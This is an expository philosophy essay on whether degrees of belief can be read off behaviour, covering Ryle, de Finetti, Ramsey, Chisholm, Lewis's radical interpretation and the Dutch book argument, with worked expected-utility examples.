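# Whether an agent's credences can be read off its behaviour

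## What credences are and what the behaviourist says about them

A credence is a degree of belief. Someone who looks out at a grey morning may be fairly confident of rain without believing outright that it will rain. Philosophers and decision theorists usually write that confidence as a number, from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. It is less obvious what the number represents, since few people could say whether their confidence in rain is 0.7 or 0.75. Since the 1920s, many decision theorists have tied the number to how a person would choose when the outcome depends on whether it rains. Behaviourism about credence is the strict form of this idea, on which having a credence is nothing more than being disposed to act in certain ways. If the strict form is right, it also matters for rationality, because an argument that people would do well to act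 in some way could also be an argument that they would do well to believe something.

The strength of a belief is a feature of the believer's attitude, not part of what is believed. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, illustrates this with his confidence that he will never be a karaoke world champion. That belief is about his singing, not about probabilities. So a creature without any concept of probability could still have credences.

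### A decision about rain

Credences guide choice only together with desires. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will come about. An exercise in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows the arithmetic. An agent has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain, and for £0.70 she can buy a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Suppose her utilities equal her net gain in pounds.

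| | Rain (credence 0.8) | No rain (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | +0.30 | −0.70 | (0.8 × 0.30) − (0.2 × 0.70) = 0.10 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she maximises expected utility, she buys. With a credence of 0.6 she would decline, since buying would have an expected utility of −0.10, and at exactly 0.7 she would be indifferent. An onlooker who sees her buy can conclude that her credence in rain is at least 0.7, but only by making assumptions about how she values money and makes decisions.

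She also prefers buying to declining, and "prefers" can mean two things here. As Elliott explains, some decision theorists treat a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another, while others treat it as an attitude of favouring one state of affairs over another, which usually but not always shows up in choice. A behaviourist needs the first meaning, because defining credence by the second would explain one state of mind by another instead of by behaviour.

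### Dispositions, and Ryle on thin ice

A disposition concerns what would happen under certain conditions. The standard examples, brittle glass and soluble sugar, come from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Calling glass brittle means that it would shatter if something struck it, even if it never breaks. Some human dispositions are nearly as simple, like a smoker's habit of lighting a pipe, but Ryle thought belief was more complicated. A man who believes that the ice is dangerously thin skates warily, warns other skaters, shudders, imagines disasters, agrees when people say that it is thin and draws conclusions from it. No single item on this list is the belief, and the list could be extended indefinitely.

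Ryle also denies that a person's own word settles what he believes. A skater may insist, to others and to himself, that the ice will bear his weight. But if he stays near the bank, won't let his children skate out to the middle and keeps glancing at the life-belts, he still has doubts. This is a case of partial belief, though Ryle doesn't assign it a number.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle did not translate statements about a person's mind into statements about what the person would do, although many readers have taken him to mean that this can always be done. His list supports the encyclopedia's reading, since it includes picturing a disaster, which a man can do while sitting still. Ryle held that a statement about a disposition is an "inference ticket", which entitles us to predict and explain what someone does but does not report a hidden state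 that causes it. The behaviourist about credence adopts this part of his view.

Other philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Ruth Barcan Marcus, held the simpler view that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head, or even whether he has a brain, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. A harder case for the view is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but gives no sign of it. A dispositionalist can reply that the man would speak up if the political climate changed, but the account then needs a growing list of conditions. Another reply is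 to count his private disapproval among the relevant dispositions, in which case the account is no longer about behaviour alone.

### De Finetti's demand for an operational definition

The need to put numbers on dispositions came from probability theory. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective school, denied that there are any objective probabilities. He took a probability of 0.8 for rain to be somebody's opinion, so he had to explain what the number describes in that person. He held that a notion has real meaning only if it has an operational definition, one that refers to observations in at least conceivable experiments. His models were the physicists Mach, Einstein and Bridgman, and he was especially struck by Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, which starts from the question of how anyone could establish that two distant events happen at the same time. For probability,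 the experiment is to have a person make a decision under uncertainty, and in the best-known version the decision is a bet.

Most commentators conclude that de Finetti was a behaviourist who defined credences by betting. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that he meant betting as a way to measure opinions that exist before anyone offers a bet. De Finetti wrote of using observable decisions to test opinions that we cannot observe directly. He worried that people do not value every unit of money equally, may not care enough about a bet for it to reveal their opinions, and have reasons to disguise those opinions from a bookmaker. If the bet defined the opinion, the bettor would have no separate opinion to disguise. Later in life, de Finetti came to favour a different method of measurement, and he gave no sign of thinking that it measured something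 else.

This is good evidence about the man himself, but it does not refute the doctrine his critics attribute to him, that a credence is whatever the betting experiment would yield. His own demand for a "definition" encourages that doctrine.

### Defining, measuring and giving evidence

Ryle's example of the skater and de Finetti's of the bettor both connect credence with behaviour. People who assert such a connection may mean that behaviour defines credence, measures it, or is evidence of it.

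If dispositions to behave define credence, then two agents who would act alike in every possible situation must have the same credences, because no other fact about them determines how confident they are.

On the measurement view, there can be more to a credence than the choices that measure it. Schwarz compares credence with mass. We can stipulate that a lump of iron has a mass of two kilograms if it balances two copies of a standard kilogram. The stipulation gives the number its meaning, but the iron would have the same mass if there were no balances and no people. Likewise, choices might fix the scale for credences even though a credence is distinct from the choices and helps cause them. A measurement can also fail when the quantity is still there, as when a pair of scales in orbit doesn't tip although the iron still has its mass.

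Hardly anyone denies that behaviour is evidence of credence, but this evidence can be imprecise or misleading. A flushed face is evidence of a fever but doesn't show how high the temperature is. If a skater keeps to the edge of a pond, that is evidence that she doubts the ice, though she may just dislike crowds.

The three views are easy to confuse because even a strict behaviourist has to treat what people actually do as evidence, since dispositions cover choices in situations that never arise and an observer sees only the few that do. Success in inferring credences from choices doesn't favour the definition either, because we would expect the same success if the measurement view were true. Elliott separates the question of when an agent has a given credence from the question of what entitles us to put numbers on credences in the way we do. He gives preferences a central place in both answers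 but denies that credences are nothing more than the preferences an agent has at a time, and he doubts that many people ever thought they were.

### Functionalism, interpretationism and Ramsey

Two other theories of mind tie belief closely to action without identifying them. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role. Something is a hard drive because of how it interacts with the rest of a computer, whatever it is made of. Similarly, a state is a belief because perception and inference tend to produce it and because it tends, along with desires, to produce action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief treats dispositionalism as the limiting case of functionalism in which only the effects count. Ryle's view falls outside even that case, because he did not think that a disposition causes the behaviour that shows it.

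Interpretationism holds that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of it assigns. For example, a woman who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on supplies believes that a hurricane may be coming if that belief makes the best sense of all this. Patrick Maher, whom Elliott quotes, applied the idea to credences and utilities. On his view, an assignment of credences and utilities is correct when it makes better sense of a person's preferences than any rival assignment. When two interpretations do equally well, some interpretationists accept that there is no fact about which is right, while David Lewis also asked which credences would be reasonable for someone with the agent's history of evidence.

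Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who first worked out how to derive credences from preferences, held that the degree of a belief is a property of the belief, and that the belief helps to produce the act, though he is often treated as a behaviourist. In "Truth and Probability", published in 1931 after his death, he called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", which he said could be vaguely expressed as the extent to which we are "prepared to act on it". Similarly, one can describe an acid's strength as the extent to which it will dissolve metal without supposing that the acid consists of the events in which it does so.

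A few pages later Ramsey does speak of "roughly" defining the degree of a belief by the odds at which the person would bet. Elliott reads this in the light of the causal language around it. Ramsey assumes, as a law of psychology, that people act on the mathematical expectation of good and bad results. If the law holds in the circumstances, the odds reveal the strength of a belief that the person already has. Ramsey's stated purpose fits this reading. In a passage that Suppes discusses in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, Ramsey complains that being told to believe a proposition to such and such an extent is not enlightening unless we know what sort of belief that would be. He therefore needs a psychological method of *measuring* belief. So there is a strong case for reading the Ramsey of this paper as an early functionalist. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, he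 abandons the paper's psychology and instead treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

### From acting to believing

Strict behaviourism about credence is worth examining in detail, even if none of Ryle, de Finetti and Ramsey held it, because there is an argument that depends on it or something close to it.

Schwarz shows why the argument tempts people. Suppose that a credence were a feeling of conviction. It would then be hard to see why rationality should require the feeling to be at its most intense whenever someone considers a truth of logic, or why the feeling should steer choices by way of expected utility. Suppose instead that having a credence consists, at least partly, in being disposed to make certain choices. Then we can judge the credence by judging the choices. In its general form the argument runs:

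1. To have a certain credence is to have certain dispositions to act.
2. It is rational to have those dispositions.
3. So it is rational to have that credence.

According to the best-known argument of this kind, the Dutch book argument, credences ought to obey the laws of probability because an agent whose betting prices violate them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

Premise 2 needs independent support. In the rain example, buying the bet was rational *because* the agent's credence was 0.8, so arguing from the purchase back to the credence would be circular. The argument can succeed only if there is a reason to act that way that doesn't depend on the credence, such as avoiding a guaranteed loss.

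The conclusion does not follow without premise 1. Schwarz imagines an offer of a million pounds to anyone who believes that the moon is made of cheese. The belief would be useful but, by the standard of evidence, irrational. If the offer instead paid people for acting as if the moon were made of cheese, it would be rational to act that way and take the money, but nothing would follow about what it is rational to believe. A defender of premise 1 will answer that someone who acts this way for money lacks the believer's full set of dispositions, since he would stop when the money stopped. That is fair, but then premise 2 has to be true of the full set, and a reason for doing one particular thing will not establish that. Premise 2 also uses "rational" for what it makes sense to do. If the conclusion is to be about what the evidence supports, the behaviourist has to hold that the two standards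 are the same for credences.

Someone who finds premise 1 too strong can claim instead that dispositions to act are only part of what a credence is. The statistician Peter Walley took nearly this position. In a passage that Elliott quotes, he requires only that beliefs entail certain dispositions and adds that "there may be more to them than that". The argument can still work by elimination. A credence of 0.6 in rain would make the agent refuse the bet at £0.70, so if it is rational for her to buy, she should not have that credence, and other prices may exclude other numbers until one is left. This assumes that she has some credence about rain and that different credences always lead to different choices. It also assumes that the rest of what a credence is gives her no reason to have a different one. If responding to the evidence is part of what a credence is, and the evidence supports 0.6,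 she has a reason for having that credence and a reason against it, and the argument does not settle which should take priority.

The other repair treats credences and dispositions as distinct and adds a normative premise that they match in a rational agent. Schwarz leaves room for this when he writes that the agent with a given credence is, "or ought to be", disposed to choose accordingly. Such a norm is ordinarily about how people should act given what they believe. Inferring the belief from the act requires the further premise that the act is rational because of how probable the agent takes the proposition to be. That premise is false when someone is paid to play-act about the moon, since the payment is what makes the act rational.

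The cases that follow test premise 1 and both repairs. Premise 1 is doubtful if two agents can have all the same dispositions to act but different credences, or the same credence but different dispositions to act. The weaker identity doesn't establish the conclusion when several credences fit the rational choices equally well. The normative link doesn't establish it when the choices are rational for a reason unrelated to how likely the agent thinks the proposition is.

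## Taking an umbrella, and how desires stand between belief and behaviour

A man who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella if he wants to stay dry. If he wants a soaking after a week of heat, he leaves the umbrella at home, though he has the same belief. He also leaves it if he thinks that umbrellas let the water through. So believing that it will rain can't be a disposition to take an umbrella. We could add "provided he wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas keep rain off", but then the definition mentions a desire and another belief, which we would have to define by behaviour as well. A man who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella only if he expects rain, so the definition of the desire would mention beliefs in turn, which makes the definitions circular.

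Philosophers usually credit this objection to two books of 1957, Roderick Chisholm's *Perceiving* and Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*, though neither relies on the umbrella. Geach was criticising an example in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, in which a gardener expects rain and therefore leaves the watering-can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place 1999) quotes Geach's reply that Ryle has tacitly assumed what the gardener wants. A corrupt servant who wanted the garden ruined could expect rain just as firmly and do none of this. Geach also mentions Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing bareheaded until a threatened shower fell. Nobody could have told from this that Johnson expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance. Place adds that, conversely, we can't predict what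 people will do from their wants alone, because we also need to know what they think will get them what they want.

### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, reached a similar result by trying to define belief in terms of behaviour. He was testing a thesis of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, which he restated as a claim about language. "James believes there are tigers in India" implies neither that there are tigers in India nor that there are none. Chisholm calls sentences like this intentional. He held that we can describe everything merely physical without them, but that to describe believing or wanting we need either intentional sentences or a special psychological vocabulary. A purely behavioural definition of belief would refute this claim, and he thought expectation offered the best chance of one.

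Suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. The proposed definition is that he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfil or failing to meet her would disrupt. Physiology might one day explain "fulfil" as reinforcement and "disrupt" as shock or surprise. But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, and then nothing is fulfilled. If we add that he must take the woman to be his aunt, we have mentioned a belief. He may also be surprised to meet her at the station because he believes he is at the bus terminal, so we need another clause about where he thinks he is. If he drops in briefly and doesn't care about his aunt, her absence may not disturb him. We could require that he be looking for her, but that brings in a desire, and a stronger desire may still distract him.

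Braithwaite's account of belief includes desire. He proposed that a man who believes a proposition will act in a way that tends to satisfy his "springs of action" if the proposition is true. Chisholm's counterexample is the people who have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive. They believed, correctly, that the water at the bottom was deep, but going over the falls did not tend to satisfy their wish. "Springs of action" would also need a definition that mentions nothing mental.

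None of this proves that a behavioural definition is impossible. Chisholm allows that simple expectancies in infants and animals might have one, and that someone might yet define human belief in terms of them. But his own attempts fail for a general reason. What people do depends on everything they believe and want, so no single belief has its own distinctive form of behaviour.

### Two people with the same umbrella

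Credences are hard to measure from behaviour because behaviour also depends on desires. Suppose Vera and Otto both assign a utility of 0 to staying dry without an umbrella and −1 to the nuisance of carrying one. Vera thinks rain is likely but only mildly dislikes a soaking, while Otto thinks rain is unlikely but can't bear getting wet. They may both take an umbrella, so that choice alone doesn't show how likely each of them thinks rain is.

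| | Vera | Otto |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Utility of a soaking | −5 | −40 |
| Expected utility of leaving the umbrella | 0.8 × (−5) = −4 | 0.1 × (−40) = −4 |
| Expected utility of taking it | −1 | −1 |
| Highest price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains | £0.80 | £0.10 |
| A certain soaking, or a chore with utility −10 | Soaking | Chore |

Two people with different credences in rain will make the same choices about umbrellas if, for each of them, the credence multiplied by the badness of a soaking is 4. Each will carry an umbrella if the nuisance of carrying it is less than 4, and leave it at home if it is more. Countless pairs of numbers have the product 4, so these choices don't determine the credence. Doubt about whether the umbrella will work adds another unknown. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain, a utility of −10 for a soaking and a credence of 0.5 that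 the umbrella will work would make the same choices, because 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 is also 4. A man who enjoys a soaking leaves the umbrella at home however likely he thinks rain is, so we can't infer his credence from his choice.

The last two rows of the table separate Vera from Otto. If someone offers them the bet at £0.50, Vera buys it and Otto doesn't. Or we can ask about their desires first, with a choice that involves no uncertainty, such as walking through a lawn sprinkler or doing a tedious chore. By varying the chore until each of them is indifferent, we learn how bad a soaking is for each, compared with the nuisance of an umbrella. The umbrella choices then yield a credence by what Elliott calls the betting formula. It divides the difference between the gamble and its outcome if there is no rain by the difference between its two outcomes. Here the gamble is leaving the umbrella at home:

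credence in rain = (U(leaving it) − U(dry)) / (U(soaked) − U(dry))

For Vera this is (−4 − 0)/(−5 − 0) = 0.8, and for Otto it is (−4 − 0)/(−40 − 0) = 0.1.

Each method relies on assumptions about the two of them. The betting prices equal their credences only if utility rises evenly with money, an extra pound is worth as much to them in the rain as in the dry, and they have no scruples about gambling. We can use the sprinkler to work out how much they mind rain only if they are certain that it is on and dislike its water as much as rainwater. The formula applies only if they maximise expected utility and their credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. Their attitudes also have to stay the same from one choice to the next. An experimenter could check many of these assumptions by offering more choices, but would have to make further assumptions to interpret the results. Ramsey, and later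 the statistician Leonard Savage, worked out conditions under which we can derive both credences and utilities from preferences without knowing either beforehand.

So observers can often learn something about an agent's credences from her behaviour, much as they can about other quantities they can't isolate. That doesn't help the strict behaviourist much, because a definition that is supposed to mention only behaviour can't include a clause like "provided she is certain that the sprinkler is on", even though an experiment can rely on one.

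### Defining belief and desire together

Place, who defended much of Ryle's account, thought that the objection proves less than people suppose. He compared belief and desire with the quantities in Ohm's law, by which the current in a wire equals the voltage across it divided by its resistance. Twelve volts across six ohms produce a current of two amperes, and so do twenty-four volts across twelve ohms. The current can't be predicted from the voltage or the resistance alone, but nobody concludes that resistance isn't a dispositional property of the wire. Similarly, belief and desire might be dispositions that produce behaviour only in combination. This answers anyone who thinks that a disposition must have its own characteristic effect, but we still need to say which disposition the belief is without assuming we know which one the desire is.

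The philosopher David Lewis built on work by Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap to define the belief and the desire at the same time. His method starts with a small theory that uses both terms. Such a theory might be that black clouds tend to make people believe it will rain, that wearing good clothes tends to make them want to stay dry, and that the belief and the desire together, but neither alone, tend to make them take an umbrella. We then replace the mental terms with variables, so the theory becomes the claim that there is a pair of states, x and y, such that black clouds tend to produce x, wearing good clothes tends to produce y, and x and y together, but neither alone, tend to make people take an umbrella. We define the belief as whatever state is x and the desire as whatever state is y.

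The result mentions clouds, clothes, umbrellas and causes, but no beliefs or desires. It is no more circular than the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2. Each equation contains both unknowns, but together they fix x at 6 and y at 4. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* quotes a passage in which Lewis calls such a definition "a package deal". A fuller theory would have variables for all the attitudes that Chisholm had to bring in, including what Jones takes the woman to be and whether he is looking for her. The theory describes only what *tends* to happen, so it can be true despite exceptions. If no states fit it exactly, its terms refer to the states that come closest, provided they come close enough.

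The clauses about clouds and clothes are essential. If the theory stated only that x and y together cause umbrella-taking, we could swap the belief and the desire and it would fit just as well, just as we can't tell from Vera's umbrella choices which factor is large. Joint definition removes the circularity, but it works only if the theory includes enough causes as well as effects to fix one assignment of beliefs and desires.

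### Lewis on how the facts determine Karl's beliefs

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks what would single out one assignment of beliefs and desires. He supposes that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history and the causal relations among his parts, but nothing yet about what he believes, desires or means. Lewis's question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how a real investigator could discover them. He assumes that two Karls who were physically alike could not differ in their attitudes. This assumption is weaker than behaviourism, because the physical facts include what happens inside Karl's head.

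Lewis takes his constraints from the common-sense theory of persons, which consists of platitudes about how beliefs and desires normally relate to each other, to the senses and to action. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to this theory. Two of the six principles Lewis draws from it supply most of the constraints on belief and desire, and the others mainly concern language.

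The Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, those beliefs and desires should make raising it a good thing to do. Lewis makes this precise with decision theory. Of the ways Karl could behave at a given time, the one he follows should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, by the credences and utilities we ascribe to him. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bodily movement. The movement of Karl's fingers along a certain path counts as behaviour, but his signing a cheque does not, because that description already implies something about his intentions.

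The Principle of Charity requires us to represent Karl, the person we are interpreting, as believing and desiring what he ought to. In its crude form, we credit him with our own opinions and values. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's different life. On this version, the same method of learning from evidence should lead approximately from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. The same basic values should also approximately produce our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's when combined with his. We should therefore ascribe to Karl the mistakes we would have made in his place. The match need only be approximate because training can change values as well as beliefs. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

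Rationalization alone permits too many interpretations. It fits Karl's umbrella-taking equally well whether we describe him as Vera or as Otto, and it would also let us say that he raises his arm because he wants a flood and thinks this will flood the town. With Charity alone, we would ignore what Karl does. If he had watched black clouds gather, we would credit him with confidence in rain even if he then hung out his washing. Lewis discusses a method based on the work of Donald Davidson, a philosopher who wrote about interpreting unknown speakers, and objects that it relies too heavily on what Karl says as a guide to his beliefs and applies the Rationalization Principle only to his desires. Lewis instead applies both principles to beliefs and desires together, before considering what Karl's words mean.

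Suppose Karl will carry an umbrella as long as the nuisance of carrying it is less than 4. If he has seen black clouds, and our way of learning from evidence would give them a credence of 0.8 in rain, then a soaking must have a utility of −5 for him. But suppose he has seen only blue sky, which supports a credence of 0.1, and that people ordinarily give a soaking a utility of about −5. Then no assignment satisfies both principles perfectly. Karl may be unreasonably confident of rain, unusually averse to water, or a bit of both, with a credence of 0.4 and a utility of −10. Lewis accepts that different compromises can be equally good, and that Karl's attitudes are then partly indeterminate.

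Lewis will not accept that two different assignments could each satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he says, this would show "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this his credo, and it is hard to treat it as more than that, since he has decided in advance how to answer any counterexample.

Lewis later revised the theory in other ways. The 1974 principle covers what Karl actually does, so if nobody ever offers Vera and Otto a bet, only charity can distinguish them. As Elliott explains, the later version also covers what Karl would do in response to evidence that he never gets. If he would run on seeing a red nose and silly shoes, this is part of his fear of clowns even if he never sees them. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also gave up interpreting Karl in isolation. On this view, the best scheme of interpretation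 is the one that best fits people of Karl's kind, and Karl has whatever attitudes it assigns to his inner states, even if they explain his own behaviour badly.

### Whose standards, and what kind of fact

One of Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's objections to interpretationism in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) concerns whose standards count in the Principle of Charity. If interpreters disagree about what Karl ought to believe, they will assign him different credences, although nothing about Karl has changed. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity relies on mere opinion, and asked in reply: "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That shows only that an interpreter has to start somewhere. A better answer is his view that the standards belong to the common theory that gives "belief" its meaning, so a community with a radically different theory would be using the word for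 something else. Smaller disagreements remain. If one interpreter takes black clouds to support a credence of 0.8 and another 0.6, they will put the utility of Karl's soaking at −5 and about −6.7 respectively. Lewis suggests that where equally good schemes conflict, we may accept only what they agree on. In that case Karl is more confident of rain than not, but there is no fact about whether his credence is 0.6 or 0.8. That seems tolerable for most people, although it abandons the idea that behaviour and evidence always fix a precise credence.

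Eriksson and Hájek also object that interpretationism presupposes a standard of rationality. If the correct interpretation has to make Karl rational, it is unclear how he could ever be irrational. Elliott answers that Lewis never required ideal rationality. On Lewis's view, common sense expects people to be only modestly rational, so the best account of Karl can include muddles and bad decisions. But the interpreter still has to assume some standard of rationality first. Anyone who argues that Karl's credences should obey the laws of probability because the best interpretation represents them as doing so is relying on a requirement that the interpreter imposed. An interpretationist can accept this, since a theory of what beliefs are need not also justify the norms for them. But the theory then can't be a neutral premise in an argument from how Karl acts to what he believes.

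The remaining objection is that interpretationism confuses interpretation with fact. Observers do the interpreting, and Karl presumably had beliefs before anyone tried to make sense of him. If the objection is about actual interpreters, it doesn't apply to Lewis, who uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question of which facts determine which. But critics can still ask why the assignment that makes the best sense of Karl should be the true one. Davidson would answer that its being true consists in nothing more than its making the best sense of him. Lewis later answered that the beliefs are physical states inside Karl, which the principles identify by their normal causes and effects. The best interpretation of Karl considered alone can therefore be wrong. Elliott lists Eriksson and Hájek among the critics who wrongly take Lewis to define beliefs by patterns of evidence and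 behaviour. They are probably wrong about Lewis's work as a whole, but the 1974 paper is easy to read that way, and Lewis himself later called it "too behaviouristic".

### How much behaviourism is left

The method of joint definition is compatible with both functionalism and behaviourism. It gives a functionalist account if x and y stand for inner states that cause people to take umbrellas. A behaviourist can instead let x and y stand for dispositions, as Place's comparison with Ohm's law suggests. The resulting view is behaviourist about whole systems of belief and desire, but not about any single credence.

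Geach thought it unscientific to stop at dispositions. He wrote that a physicist would be impatient with someone who said that magnetised iron differs from other iron only in what would happen if we did certain things to it, and who saw no need to look for an actual difference. Place replies that Ryle was explaining what statements about dispositions mean and did not object to physicists explaining why iron has its dispositions. Place calls the gap between Ryle's view and the view that beliefs are brain states "wafer thin".

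The gap is wider for credences, as an example from Lewis shows. In a certain model of pocket calculator, a particular hardware state is the state of having a certain number stored in register 17. One calculator is made with a defect that stops this state from having its usual effects. Lewis holds that this calculator still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because of what the state does in others of the same model. Similarly, a man might have the inner state that is confidence in rain in nearly everyone else, although it doesn't lead him to the usual choices. A second man could have all the same dispositions to act but lack that state. On Lewis's view the two men can have different credences, which strict behaviourism rules out. One may doubt that a calculator really stores a number it can't use. But if Lewis is right about such cases, which he thinks must be exceptional,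 his theory is not a form of behaviourism.

Even a behaviourist who rejects the calculator example has to revise the argument from rational action to rational belief. Suppose we show that it is rational to be disposed to carry an umbrella whenever the nuisance is less than 4. It follows at most that it is rational to have a credence in rain and a dislike of a soaking whose product is 4. Vera and Otto both meet that condition. To conclude that a credence of 0.8 is rational, we would need a separate reason to think that a soaking is only as bad as Vera finds it.

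## The bettor whose prices are taken for credences

Vera would pay up to £0.80 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and Otto would pay up to £0.10. An agent's betting price for a proposition is the price at which she is indifferent between buying and selling a bet that pays £1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. She prefers to buy below that price and to sell above it. Most readers have taken de Finetti, whatever he intended, to define credence as betting price, so that Vera's credence in rain is 0.8 because her price is £0.80. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, quotes a passage in which de Finetti praises his definition for raising probability above the level of "verbal diarrhoea".

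The bet is meant to avoid the umbrella problem by replacing the soaking with a prize of known value. If an agent cares only about money, and each pound is worth as much to her as the last, her utilities are her gains in pounds and only her credence can vary. A credence of x gives the bet an expected payoff of (x × £1) + ((1 − x) × £0) = £x, so she should buy below £x and sell above it. The £1 prize is a unit of measurement, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares to the standard kilogram. De Finetti insisted on small stakes, since people may treat a bet that risks their house differently from one that risks a pound.

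Most people never bet on the weather, so the definition has to concern how they would bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, therefore focus on dispositions to bet instead of actual bets.

### A guaranteed loss

Suppose that Ida has a betting price of £0.80 for rain and also of £0.80 for no rain. A bookmaker sells her both bets.

| | Rain | No rain |
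|---|---|---|
| Gain from the bet on rain, bought for £0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Gain from the bet on no rain, bought for £0.80 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Total | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Ida has paid £1.60 for a guaranteed £1. Bookmakers call a combination of bets a book, and a Dutch book is one that guarantees a loss to one side. If she had priced each bet at £0.30, the bookmaker would have bought both from her for £0.60 and collected £1.

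The laws of probability require every credence to be at least 0, a logical truth to have a credence of 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true to equal the sum of the credences in each. Rain and no rain are incompatible and one of them must be true, so Ida's two prices should add up to 1, and they don't. According to the Dutch book theorem, whenever an agent's betting prices break any of these laws, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss.

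The proof takes the laws one at a time. An agent with a price below 0 would pay someone to take a bet from her, and would lose more if the bet won. If her price for a bet on a logical truth is £0.90, she will sell it at that price and be certain to pay out £1. If her price is £1.10, she will buy the bet and collect only £1. For the law about sums, suppose her prices are £0.40 for a bet on one horse, £0.20 for a bet on another in the same race, and £0.50 for a bet that one of the two will win. She buys the first two for £0.60 and sells the third for £0.50. If either horse wins, she collects £1 and pays it to the buyer of the third bet, so she loses £0.10 whatever happens. If her price for the third bet is more than the sum of the other two, the bookmaker buys the first two from her and sells her the third.

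John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse theorem in 1955. If an agent's prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. This is because someone who values bets by expected payoff makes a bet only if her expected gain is not negative. When her credences obey the laws, her expected gain from several bets is the sum of her expected gains from each, so it isn't negative either, as it would be if she lost money in every possible outcome.

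Together with the betting definition, the theorem yields an argument from acting to believing:

1. To have a credence of x in a proposition is to have a betting price of x for it.
2. An agent whose betting prices break the laws of probability is disposed to accept bets that together guarantee a loss.
3. It is irrational to have that disposition.
4. So it is irrational to have credences that break the laws of probability.

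This would establish probabilism, the thesis that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. It would not determine how confident anyone should be of rain. If Vera's credences are 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, and Otto's are 0.1 and 0.9, both are safe from Dutch books.

### Prices that are not credences

The owner of a football team has a credence of 0.3 that it will win on Saturday. He still pays £0.60 for a bet that returns £1 if it wins, as he does every week, because he would feel like a traitor otherwise. He won't sell the bet at any price, since that would mean betting against his own side. If we go by what he pays, his credence is at least 0.6. There is no price at which he would as soon buy as sell, so the definition implies that he has no credence about the match. But his doubt that the team will win shows in his other behaviour, since he hasn't booked a room for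 the victory dinner and has told his wife that he'll be home early.

A behaviourist might answer that loyalty is worth £0.30 to the bettor and that we should subtract it from the price. But then her definition of credence refers to a desire, which defining credence by bets was supposed to avoid. She might instead define his credence by everything he is disposed to do, including booking dinners. That may be a better theory, but it no longer equates each credence with a price, so the Dutch book theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

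A puritan who thinks gambling is a sin won't buy or sell any bet, yet he brings in the hay when the sky turns black. By the definition, he has no credences. A natural reply is that he would pay £0.80 for a bet on rain if he lost his scruples, but losing his religion might change his other opinions too. And the obvious reason he would pay £0.80 and not £0.10 is that he is already fairly confident of rain.

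Even people who bet only for money don't always value bets by their expected payoff. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli observed that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man, and proposed that the utility of money is its logarithm, so that doubling someone's wealth always adds the same amount of utility. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concerns someone who owns £1, has a credence of 0.5 in rain and can buy a £1 bet on rain for £0.40. Her expected gain is £0.10. But she would end up with either £1.60 or £0.60, which have utilities of about 0.47 and −0.51. Buying therefore has an expected utility of about −0.02, while keeping her £1 has a utility of 0, so she should decline. With the same utility function, she would buy the bet only for less than about £0.38 and sell it only for more than about £0.62. Between those prices she would rather not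 bet, so she has no betting price even though her credence is 0.5.

Need can push a price the other way, so that it overstates the bettor's credence. Suppose a traveller has £1.50, the bus home costs £1.70 and the alternative is a fifty-minute walk in the rain. A stranger offers to take her £1.50, toss a coin and give her £1.70 if it lands heads. She should accept, although she thinks heads no more likely than tails. If we divided what she pays by what she might receive, we would put her credence in heads at about 0.88.

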